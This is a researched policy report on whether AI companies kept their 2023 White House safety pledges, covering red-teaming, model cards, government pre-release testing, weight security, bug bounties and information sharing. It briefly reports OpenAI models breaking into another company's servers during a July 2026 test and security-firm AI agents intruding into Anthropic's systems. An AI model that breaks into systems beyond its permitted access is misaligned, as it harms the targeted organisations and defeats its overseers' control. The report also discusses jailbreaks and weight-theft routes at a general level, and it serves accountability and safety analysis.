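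The case is stronger for adversarial testing. The pledge requires companies to publish "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". According to Wang and colleagues, Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta all described their testing without giving the results. Readers don't have to guess whether these companies did the testing, because the companies' own documents describe it.

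Even so, it is unclear whether the July 2023 text, which Amazon, Google and Meta signed, covers their later flagship models, so the missing results may not be a breach. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship without trying to settle this.

### Whether the pledges changed what companies did

Even a perfect score would not show that the pledges had changed a company's behaviour. The researchers gave some points for work that began before the pledges existed. Meta earned two for supporting research on climate change and offering free teaching materials on AI, and the sources the researchers cite for both date from 2022. Salesforce's point on protecting children rests on a source from 2019, four years before the company signed.

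Giving companies credit for existing practices is fair as a test of compliance, because a company can keep a promise by continuing what it already does. But the scores don't show that the White House influenced the companies' behavior, since the six Forum members might have scored just as highly if Biden had never invited anyone to sign.

To measure the effect of the White House pledges, researchers would need to score the companies' documents from before July 2023 with the same questions and compare the results. They would also need a comparison group, because companies were publishing more about AI for other reasons, including competition and new government policies. Mistral AI, Naver and xAI might work, since they build AI models but did not sign the pledges. They did sign similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so the most reliable comparison would use documents from before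 then.

Even this would leave some doubt, because companies chose whether to sign, and those already inclined to publish safety information may have been more likely to sign. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have measured any such effect. They recommend progress reports partly because these could help show whether companies changed their behavior after making their promises.

### Other scorecards

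*Do companies' AI Safety Policies meet government best practice?*, a 2023 review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, scored AI companies against a different standard: recommendations from the UK government. Companies including Meta and Microsoft had set out their safety policies for the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn. Such a review can show whether a policy covers what the government recommended, but not whether staff follow it.

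The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual study on which Wang and colleagues based their method, uses 100 indicators. They cover the data and computing power behind a model, the model's abilities and risks, and how people use it after its release. Because the index measures transparency, withholding information is meant to lower a company's score, and there is little doubt about what a zero means. But a high score does not mean a company has kept a promise about security or testing. AI Lab Watch, another project that scores AI companies, also maintains a page on their commitments.

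Wang and colleagues found that all of these projects, like their own, were hampered by how little outsiders can learn about what happens inside the companies. The projects also tended to find large differences between companies, though the size of the gaps varied with the scoring system.

Scorecards can still help people put pressure on companies. Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology and telecommunications firms on their respect for users' rights since 2015. Lauren Kogen studied its 2018 index using internal documents and interviews, including with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. According to Wang and colleagues, Kogen found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could adapt to their own purposes. A campaigner can use a low score to ask a company why it has published so little, but the company does not have to answer.

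## Could anyone tell whether models were red-teamed as promised?

A company that reports red-teaming a model may mean only that somebody tested it. A company that kept the whole pledge could also claim that the tests covered every risk on the White House's list, that independent experts took part and that the testing was thorough. Many readers would also assume that the results could have changed the release. The red-teaming pledge does not explicitly require this, but the reporting pledge implies that companies test whether a model is fit to release, and such testing has little point if the company will launch the model whatever the results.

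Most of the public evidence for these claims comes from system cards, also called model cards, in which developers report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The table shows how well a good card could support each claim.

| Claim | What a system card can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A test took place | The methods and results | Whether the account is accurate, and whether the tests came before release |
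| The tests covered every listed risk | A section on each risk, or a visible gap | How much attention each risk got |
| Independent experts took part | Their names | Which version they had, for how long, and what the company let them publish |
| The testing was thorough | Hours, staff numbers and methods | Whether that was enough, since the pledge sets no minimum |
| The results could have changed the release | The company's rule for release and its final risk rating | Who saw the results before the decision, and whether a bad one would have stopped the launch |

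Everything in the middle column comes from the company. A card can at best make a claim specific enough for somebody else to check.

### Which companies described their tests

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 signatories on documents published by the end of 2024. Seven got a point for internal red-teaming and eight for external red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for covering all the listed risks.

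At least ten signatories said publicly that their own staff had tested a model or product, more than the figure of seven suggests. Adobe, IBM and Inflection described such tests but got no point because their documents did not make clear that the tests covered misuse, risks to society and national security.

The scores for external testing are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Nvidia earned its point by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge at DEF CON in August 2023. But the pledge promised outside experts for every major release in scope, and Nvidia's flagship model came out in 2024, so it cannot have been tested there. Amazon got a zero because the researchers found "no relevant evidence" of external red-teaming, but according to a later entry in the same table, Amazon reported using external red-teaming and did not give the results. IBM and Inflection also said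 they had brought in outsiders, but got no credit because they gave so little detail.

Companies could, with almost no effort, make their red-teaming claims much easier to check by naming their outside testers. A journalist or researcher could then ask the testers when they had access to the model and what they found, although a confidentiality agreement might limit what they could say.

### Whether the tests covered every listed risk

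Most of the companies that did not earn the point for coverage had tested for several of the listed risks. According to Wang and colleagues, Google's technical report on Gemini described tests for weapons risks and societal risks, but not for risks from a model using tools and interacting with other systems. They also found no evidence that Amazon or Meta had tested for those risks or for self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself.

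Microsoft lost the point because PyRIT, a red-teaming framework it publishes, does not include self-replication. This is weak evidence, since PyRIT is a set of tools and does not show which tests Microsoft ran on a particular model. Anthropic's point is also debatable, because the reason given for it covers national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not self-replication or tool use. The researchers cite Anthropic's published tests of autonomous replication under a different indicator, which fills the self-replication gap, but the stated reason alone would not have met the standard they applied to Google.

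In July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company did not specifically test for it but did assess its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor.

Meta's reply is better evidence than a zero in a scorecard because the company confirmed that it ran no dedicated test of whether its model could copy itself. Testing hacking ability instead has some value, since a model that can break into computers may find it easier to copy itself onto them. But such a test could miss a model's ability to copy itself using passwords or cloud accounts that its operator has given it.

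Even so, Meta did not clearly break its promise. It pledged to give "significant attention" to self-replication and could argue that testing for a precursor counts. The July 2023 wording also covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier, so Meta might not have had to test some of its models at all.

Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that even where companies claimed comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders did not know the results or exactly what the companies were testing for. A list of risk categories in a system card only partly solves this, because testing for "biological risks" could mean asking a model a dozen multiple-choice questions or working with virologists for several months.

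### One week of testing for GPT-4o

The best public evidence on how thoroughly models are tested concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

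OpenAI did not dispute that the tests were done in a week. A representative of its preparedness team, which runs them, said that this was enough time to complete them but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and "just not the best way to do it". A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", that it had conducted extensive internal and external tests to comply with the White House commitments, and that it would allow more time in future.

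The week covered the new preparedness tests, but not necessarily all the red-teaming of GPT-4o. In the weeks before, the team held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars according to the representative. The pledge offers no way to decide between a critic who calls the schedule reckless and OpenAI's possible answer that the team finished every test it had planned, though both positions would be reasonable.

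The same story gives rare evidence of whether test results could have changed a release. The representative described a "fallback plan" agreed with senior executives in April. If the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. That would have been a real consequence, but only if people recognised an alarming result in time, and the team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

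OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* is dated 8 August 2024, about three months after the model launched. It includes risk ratings and a rule that OpenAI may deploy only models rated "medium" or below with safeguards in place. Readers can check that the model's rating satisfies the rule, but they have to trust OpenAI that the rating was right and that the people who approved the launch had seen it.

Outsiders also have a hard time telling whether OpenAI kept its promise to allow more time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had substantially cut the time and resources it devoted to safety testing, according to a timeline in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. If companies published the dates and staff hours for each round of tests, outsiders could at least compare one release with the next.

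### Late and missing safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. The company said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so by that description the 2023 pledges very probably covered it. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) called the omission an apparent violation of Google's promises to the US government and at international summits. Google told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

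Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model, with only a brief section on safety tests. In the card, Google promised a detailed technical report once per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. According to TIME, Google added a 17-page document on 28 April with details of specific evaluations. In that document, Google concluded that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking.

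Transformer argued in a piece on Google's broken promises that without a model card, outsiders had no idea whether Google had done any safety evaluations. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, said the late and thin card suggested that Google had not finished its tests before release. But he said Google might instead have finished testing and adopted a policy of holding back the results until the model was available to all its users, a possibility that *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) also reported. Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

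Companies can finish their tests on time and still be slow to write them up, so a late model card is weak evidence that the tests were late. But Google's defence on testing makes the delay harder to excuse, because if the tests were complete by 25 March, Google had results that day and chose not to publish them.

Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow at the full launch. Days earlier, as TIME pointed out, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The 2023 pledge requires a report for each "significant" public release in scope but sets no deadline, so Google could argue that its report wasn't late. A report that arrives a month after the public gets the model is of little use to anyone deciding at launch whether to trust it.

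OpenAI had a similar delay with Deep Research, a tool that does online research for users. The company launched it in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, released that April. Kahn and Nolan reported that OpenAI justified this by saying GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. OpenAI released those two models two days after GPT-4.1.

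This reasoning closely follows the scope clause of the 2023 pledges, which exempts models weaker than the best available. If GPT-4.1 was out of scope, OpenAI had not promised to red-team it or publish a report on it, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it had done any red-teaming. Yet OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which it had thought needed a full risk assessment.

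Reporting at launch improved in some cases. OpenAI published a report on GPT-5 the day it released the model in August 2025, according to TIME. Google now gathers its model cards on one public page, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which makes a missing card easier to notice. A footnote there says Gemini 2.0 Pro was released "as an experimental model only". Google used the same label to explain the missing report on that model's successor. The developer still decides which releases need a card.

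### Early access for the UK government

Government testers could avoid some of these problems by examining a model before its release. The 2023 pledges did not promise them access, but the UK government believed it had secured this elsewhere. At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that leading AI companies and governments had agreed to work together on testing new models "before they are released".

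The companies and the UK AI Safety Institute soon described their arrangement differently. According to China Daily, people close to the companies told the Financial Times in February 2024 that the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of the institute's tests, and urged the institute to work faster. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released".

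In April, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute a model before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The AI Safety Newsletter, which summarised the story, noted that Anthropic had released Claude 3 without giving the institute time to test it first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

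The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) gave a more positive account in 2024, writing that it had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed" and had seen real engagement from the leading companies following "the testing agreement at Bletchley", where the summit was held. Testing one model is consistent with Politico's report that only one company had given early access.

Neither side published a text that would settle what the other companies had agreed to, so it is unclear whether they broke a promise. If they agreed to hand over every major model before launch, Anthropic broke the agreement with Claude 3. But if the agreement was only to work together on testing, a company could withhold a model and still cooperate by discussing methods with the institute. The UK government's agreement had the same weakness as the White House pledges, but to a greater degree, because the public could at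 least read the pledges.

*UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that by November 2024 the institute had tested 16 models in a year without any statutory powers. The total does not show how many were tested before release. Google took months to say who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked in April 2025 whether it had submitted the model to the British or American institute. In late August, after 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its international safety commitments, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK institute only after release. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers. The April document had mentioned external testers without naming them.

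Google told Fortune (2025) that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK institute. The institute did check Gemini 2.5 Pro, but after its release, so the check could not have informed the decision to release it. The White House text describes external testing as part of making products safe "before introducing them to the public", but only in its preamble, not in the red-teaming pledge.

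Access to new models was in doubt again by September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the UK institute, which the government had renamed the AI Security Institute, would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

### Early access for the US government

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after public release, as Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* reported. The American and British institutes had already pledged to work together on safety evaluations, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version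 of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release that December, and published findings on both. The public therefore had evidence, independent of the developers, that outsiders had tested those two models.

The Trump administration kept the arrangement but renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which renegotiated the two agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) describes terms that allow tests before and after release and let developers supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers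 can then see what a model can do without a product's filters hiding it.

Only four of the 16 companies that signed the 2023 pledges appear in these announcements: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI also appears but never signed the pledges. The agreements are voluntary, and a government test under them is not a licence to release a model.

Less is public about a newer testing programme. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but still had not released it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the process were confidential. The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, has a key role, but its deputy director did not say which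 companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

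Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack could help attackers. Publishing the names of the participating companies or the general terms of the framework seems less likely to help them. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a particular model went through the programme.

### Why a government test does not check the company's tests

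Government testers, like members of the public who try out a chatbot, cannot tell from a model's answers what its developer tested. If a model gives them serious help with weapons and the system card does not mention this, they do not know whether the company missed the problem or left it out. The discrepancy may also arise because they tested a version without safeguards, while the card describes the finished product.

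A government that tests a model itself can directly confirm that independent experts examined it, because it knows what its own staff did. But the test covers only some of the risks listed in the pledge. Tests aimed at national security may cover weapons and hacking in depth but leave out bias and discrimination.

Testers could check the company's work by asking for its test plans and results, then choosing a sample of the tests to repeat on the same version of the model. Matching results would be good evidence that the company had reported those tests accurately. Access to the model, which is what the US agreements were announced as providing, is not enough on its own for this kind of check.

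## Could anyone tell whether model weights were kept secure?

The pledge on unreleased weights commits companies to limiting access to staff whose jobs require it, running an insider threat programme, and storing and using the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". The White House kept this wording for the September 2023 signatories.

Calling model weights "secure" means little without naming the attacker. Storage that keeps out a hobbyist may not stop a criminal gang, and even storage that does may be easily accessible to an engineer who already has a password.

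### Secure against whom?

RAND, a US research organisation, tried to fill this gap with *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. They also described five levels of security, each defined by the attackers that a system at that level could probably stop.

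| Level | Attackers | Examples of what an assessor would look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor authentication, basic security training for staff |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights held only on servers, monitoring of every copy on the network, security reviews by outsiders |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | An insider threat programme, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, sweeps for hidden devices |
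| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups on standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, occasional integrity tests of employees |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of security |

A company could honestly call its storage secure at any of the first four levels. RAND considered the fifth impossible to achieve in 2024.

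The insider threat programme that the companies promised first appears at level 3, so a company at level 2 could defend itself well against most outside hackers and still lack the programme it had pledged. RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system at level 2.

An assessor would also have trouble judging the promise on access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. An assessor who found 300 names on an access list could not call that a breach without asking what each person did and whether they could do the same work through a more restricted tool.

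Checking the main storage site would not be enough either. RAND points out that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, and a single badly protected copy can defeat an otherwise careful system. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which would fail level 2. The speaker named no company, so the remark is weak evidence about any one signatory, but it gives an assessor a good reason to check laptops as well as data centres.

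Even a thorough assessor would have to use judgement. RAND says its levels are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and that deciding which real systems meet them is "challenging and even controversial". Its experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought level 3 would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An assessor today might also want to treat a company's own models as possible attackers, since OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers during a test in July 2026, as the Californian broadcaster KQED reported.

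### What the companies disclosed

Wang and colleagues asked three questions about weight security, one for each promise. Eleven of the 16 signatories scored zero. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two points each, Amazon and Google earned one each, and none got full marks.

Only Anthropic received the point for having an insider risk programme. The researchers awarded it because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable, indicates that such a programme exists, though it does little more than that. Anthropic missed the point for limiting access because it had written about its access management tools but had not specifically said that it restricted access to the weights. OpenAI and Microsoft both wrote that they had built a secure research environment and controlled who could enter it.

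Some of the zeros are very weak evidence of poor security. The pledge covers only unreleased weights, and Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so Llama 3.3, the flagship the researchers chose, needed protection only until its release. Amazon got no point for an insider threat programme because the researchers found no evidence "specific to Nova", its family of models, but a company-wide programme would presumably cover Nova too.

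OpenAI also scored zero on insider threats. Yet at some point it had an insider risk team, whose job included keeping model weights from outsiders. OpenAI later dismissed some of the team's members, as Zafar relayed in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. The Information broke the story, and OpenAI confirmed the changes to it. The dismissals do not show when OpenAI set up the team, or whether the changes made it weaker or stronger. They do suggest that a zero on this question is poor evidence that a company has no programme, which is consistent with the worked example on silence.

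### Whether companies have good reason for secrecy

A detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept that disclosing security measures in full could undermine them. RAND's fourth security level includes treating details of how weights are secured as sensitive.

But this justifies withholding only some of the facts. Thieves gain almost nothing from learning that a company has an insider threat programme, because any competent thief would assume it had one. They would gain much more from a list of staff with access or a description of what triggers an alarm. Wang and colleagues note that at least one company had disclosed enough to earn each of the three points, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk.

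A company could also publish the RAND level it had reached and the name of whoever checked. This would be far more informative than the word "secure", but a company at level 2 would be publicly admitting that it was not ready for attacks by organised criminals.

A confidential inspection avoids most of this conflict because the inspector sees the records but publishes only a conclusion. The US government has already accepted similar terms for examining models. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can give government evaluators access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order requires safeguards for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against insider risk, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The review is voluntary and covers models, not developers'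 security, but officials could presumably agree to similar protections for a company's access logs.

Inspectors also create a risk, because their files on a company's weaknesses would be well worth stealing. RAND lists going through vendors who hold information about the target as one way to steal weights, and notes that even US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches. Inspectors could reduce the risk by reading records on the company's premises without taking copies.

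### Security incidents that became public

Without inspections, the public has had to rely mostly on leaks, lawsuits and criminal cases, which are poor evidence of whether companies kept the pledge. The companies promised precautions, and a determined thief can defeat reasonable ones, so a theft does not prove that a company broke the pledge.

A lack of reported breaches does not prove that a company kept its model weights secure. According to RAND, most of the more advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and many national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states never became public. A company that monitors its systems closely may report more incidents than a careless one.

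The clearest case of a signatory losing control of its weights happened before the pledges. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared online shortly after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. RAND cites this leak and one at the French company Mistral as evidence that leading models have already leaked irreversibly. The public found out about the LLaMA leak because somebody posted the files. If a thief had kept them private, outsiders might have had no evidence of the theft.

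In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but the public did not learn of the intrusion until The New York Times reported it in July 2024. The intrusion did not break OpenAI's pledge to the White House to protect its model weights, because the company made that pledge in July 2023 and, by the Times's account, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. But the delay in disclosure shows that outsiders cannot assume they would hear about a serious intrusion.

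In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with companies in China. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026. The files he stole described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its models, not the models' weights. Ding had copied most of the files before Google signed the pledge. He resigned at the end of 2023, and within days Google learned that he had appeared at a Beijing conference as the chief executive of another company, according to Mugglehead's *Engineer charged with stealing Google's AI secrets for China, arrested in California*.

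The conviction is still relevant to the pledge, which uses protection for trade secrets as the standard for protecting the weights. Apple, another signatory, made a similar problem public itself when it sued OpenAI in July 2026. Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026) reported that Apple alleged a "rare" bug had let a former employee reach confidential information on its servers for weeks after leaving to join OpenAI. That dispute is about consumer devices, and Apple has yet to prove its claims.

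Know-how is also harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that the techniques behind an AI system are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and that a thief can learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A company could therefore keep its weights safe and still lose valuable secrets through its meetings.

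In October 2026 US prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room that he had no authority to enter. Officials said he was trying to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reported. The defence has asked the public to withhold judgement, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

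This case could count for or against OpenAI's insider threat programme. An employee allegedly planted a recorder in one of the company's most sensitive rooms. But OpenAI staff found it about two days later, according to Bot Mutiny, and prosecutors cite camera footage of the engineer near the room on several dates. The company then reported the discovery to the FBI and dismissed him, Lacsina wrote in *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*. RAND's third level includes routine sweeps for unauthorised devices. If such a sweep found the recorder, the programme worked well, but somebody may have found it behind the television by chance.

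The same month, a security start-up called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet, Cathedral said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said it had not exposed weights, source code or conversations. If so, Anthropic's separation of its weights from its business systems may have worked, or Cathedral's agents may not have tried to go further. Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word about what the agents could have reached, as they have to take OpenAI's word about the recorder.

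### Bug bounties are easier to check

A company has to advertise a bug bounty, so it cannot plausibly claim to need secrecy. For that reason, Wang and colleagues found the low scores on this pledge especially surprising. Companies averaged 34%, and eight of the 16 scored zero.

The average somewhat understates compliance. The researchers awarded one point for a new bounty and one for adding AI systems to an existing programme, but the White House text requires only one of the two. Eight companies earned at least one point, so on the researchers' own evidence half the signatories had kept the pledge, rather than a third.

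The zeros for bounty programmes are also more informative than those for weight security. Apple's programme covered the cloud computers that process users' AI requests, but not its AI systems. Salesforce claimed credit for its programme without specifying that it covered AI. Salesforce might have paid researchers for reporting a flaw in a model, but they would have had no reason to look for one if they did not know about the reward.

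Even programmes that earned points can exclude important flaws. In July 2024 Transformer reported that bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other methods of making a model help with misuse. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed companies for AI Lab Watch, said OpenAI's bounty excluded all problems with its models. Wang and colleagues nonetheless gave OpenAI both points, based on documents from 2024 or earlier.

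Stein-Perlman thought the wording was so vague that a bounty with many such exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment". The text partly supports him. It mentions "unsafe behaviors" when describing new bounties, but for existing programmes companies need only "include AI systems". A company that extends an old programme to ordinary software bugs in its chatbot could therefore claim to have kept the pledge while refusing to pay for jailbreaks. That would defeat much of the purpose, but anyone can read the programme's terms and make that argument. Critics cannot assess weight security in the same way, because they do not know what the company does.

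Some terms have improved. Anthropic already ran a bounty for safety problems in its models, and in 2024 it added a scheme for finding universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. But the safety bounty was open only to people Anthropic invited.

### The legal risk to outside testers

A company can close the accounts of people who look for flaws outside a bounty programme, or threaten to sue them. Testing a model's safeguards usually requires trying to defeat them, which many companies' terms of use forbid. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to take either action against people who research safety in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Wang and colleagues cite their finding that companies' policies on AI bounties and outside research were unclear and uneven,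 and their argument that fear of legal reprisal discourages people from reporting flaws.

US law has given these testers little help since. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt AI safety research from the copyright rule against breaking digital locks. The US Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, not from that rule. This left the solution largely to the companies. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other firms, published a standard promise that companies can choose to adopt, authorising good-faith AI research and ruling out legal action over it.

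Such promises usually protect only testers who follow a company's rules, and the two sides may disagree about whether a tester did. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bounty programme, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Companies have good reason to forbid strangers from breaking into systems that hold customers' details, but these rules also stop outsiders from testing how well a company protects its weights.

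## Could anyone tell whether companies shared information about risks?

A company could keep the firmest part of the information-sharing pledge by joining a forum on safety standards. The White House text does not require companies to share information about risks through the forum, and it lets them judge how far to engage with governments.

The title of the pledge goes slightly further, requiring companies to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments. But joining a forum is arguably a step toward sharing. A company could join one, send an employee to its meetings and never tell anybody about a dangerous ability it had found in a model. That would defeat the purpose of the pledge, but a critic would struggle to identify which part of the wording the company had violated.

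### What the companies earned points for

Wang and colleagues scored companies on four questions about this pledge. Every company earned the point for joining a forum, but almost none did for sharing any information with the government.

| Question | Companies that got the point | What the points rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Has the company joined a forum on safety standards? | 16 (100%) | Membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium |
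| Does it share non-public information with other companies? | 9 (56%) | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum (six companies) or the AI Alliance (IBM and Salesforce); Scale AI's point is unexplained |
| Does it belong to a forum that shares information on risks? | 7 (44%) | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum (six companies); commitments on sharing information about child sexual abuse material (Stability AI) |
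| Does it share non-public information with the government? | 2 (12.5%) | Agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to models (Anthropic and OpenAI) |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology set up the consortium. Joining it was enough to earn a company the first point because the consortium works on safety standards. To earn the point for sharing information on risks, a company had to belong to a forum that restricts both who can join and what members do with sensitive information. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the consortium's members exchanged any such information.

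The consortium also did not count as sharing with the government, even though a government agency set it up. For that point, the researchers wanted evidence that a company regularly gave the government information the public did not have, and they found no evidence that companies did this through the consortium. They also gave no credit for selling AI to federal agencies, testifying to Congress or answering investigators. Cohere and Stability AI had both taken part in a Senate forum on AI, but they had not initiated it and it was not ongoing.

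Companies earned 34 points on this pledge, 30 of them for belonging to a group. Even the two points for sharing information with the government were based on access agreements, and an official who can test a model has not necessarily been told what the company's own staff found in it.

The points for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum also look generous given the dates. The scorers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, and the Forum's members did not sign an agreement to share information until March 2025. The Forum's announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, describes earlier "preliminary briefings" on what members had published, including Anthropic's work on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on threats. The Forum had helped to notify researchers at other member firms of this work. Unless it did so before publication, the briefings may not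 have met the scorers' requirement that companies share more than they publish.

Inflection, which had promised to share its key findings when it signed, earned only one point out of four, for joining the consortium.

### Whether publishing counts as sharing

Meta claimed to have kept this pledge by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. But Wang and colleagues counted that material towards the separate pledge on public reporting instead, and gave points for information sharing only when it went beyond public disclosure.

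The researchers' reading, that the pledge covers only non-public information, is better than Meta's. If publishing were enough, the information-sharing pledge would add little to the reporting pledge. Publishing would also be a poor way to share some of the information the pledge covers. A company that discovers a reliable way to make chatbots help with weapons should warn other developers before it tells the world. Meta still has an argument, because the researchers added the word "non-public" themselves. The White House text does not specify that the information must be private, and governments and rival companies can read a public report.

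Meta still earned three of the four points, because it had joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024.

### What the Frontier Model Forum says its members exchange

The agreement of March 2025 came 20 months after the Forum was founded with a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing information among companies, governments and others. It covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting training data;
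- threats, including the people trying to break into or manipulate models and the methods they use;
- "capabilities of concern", such as helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and computer security prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The Forum's longer account that May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), added that recipients may use shared information only for safety and security, for example to improve their safeguards or design better tests. It reported "concrete safety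 and security improvements across member firms".

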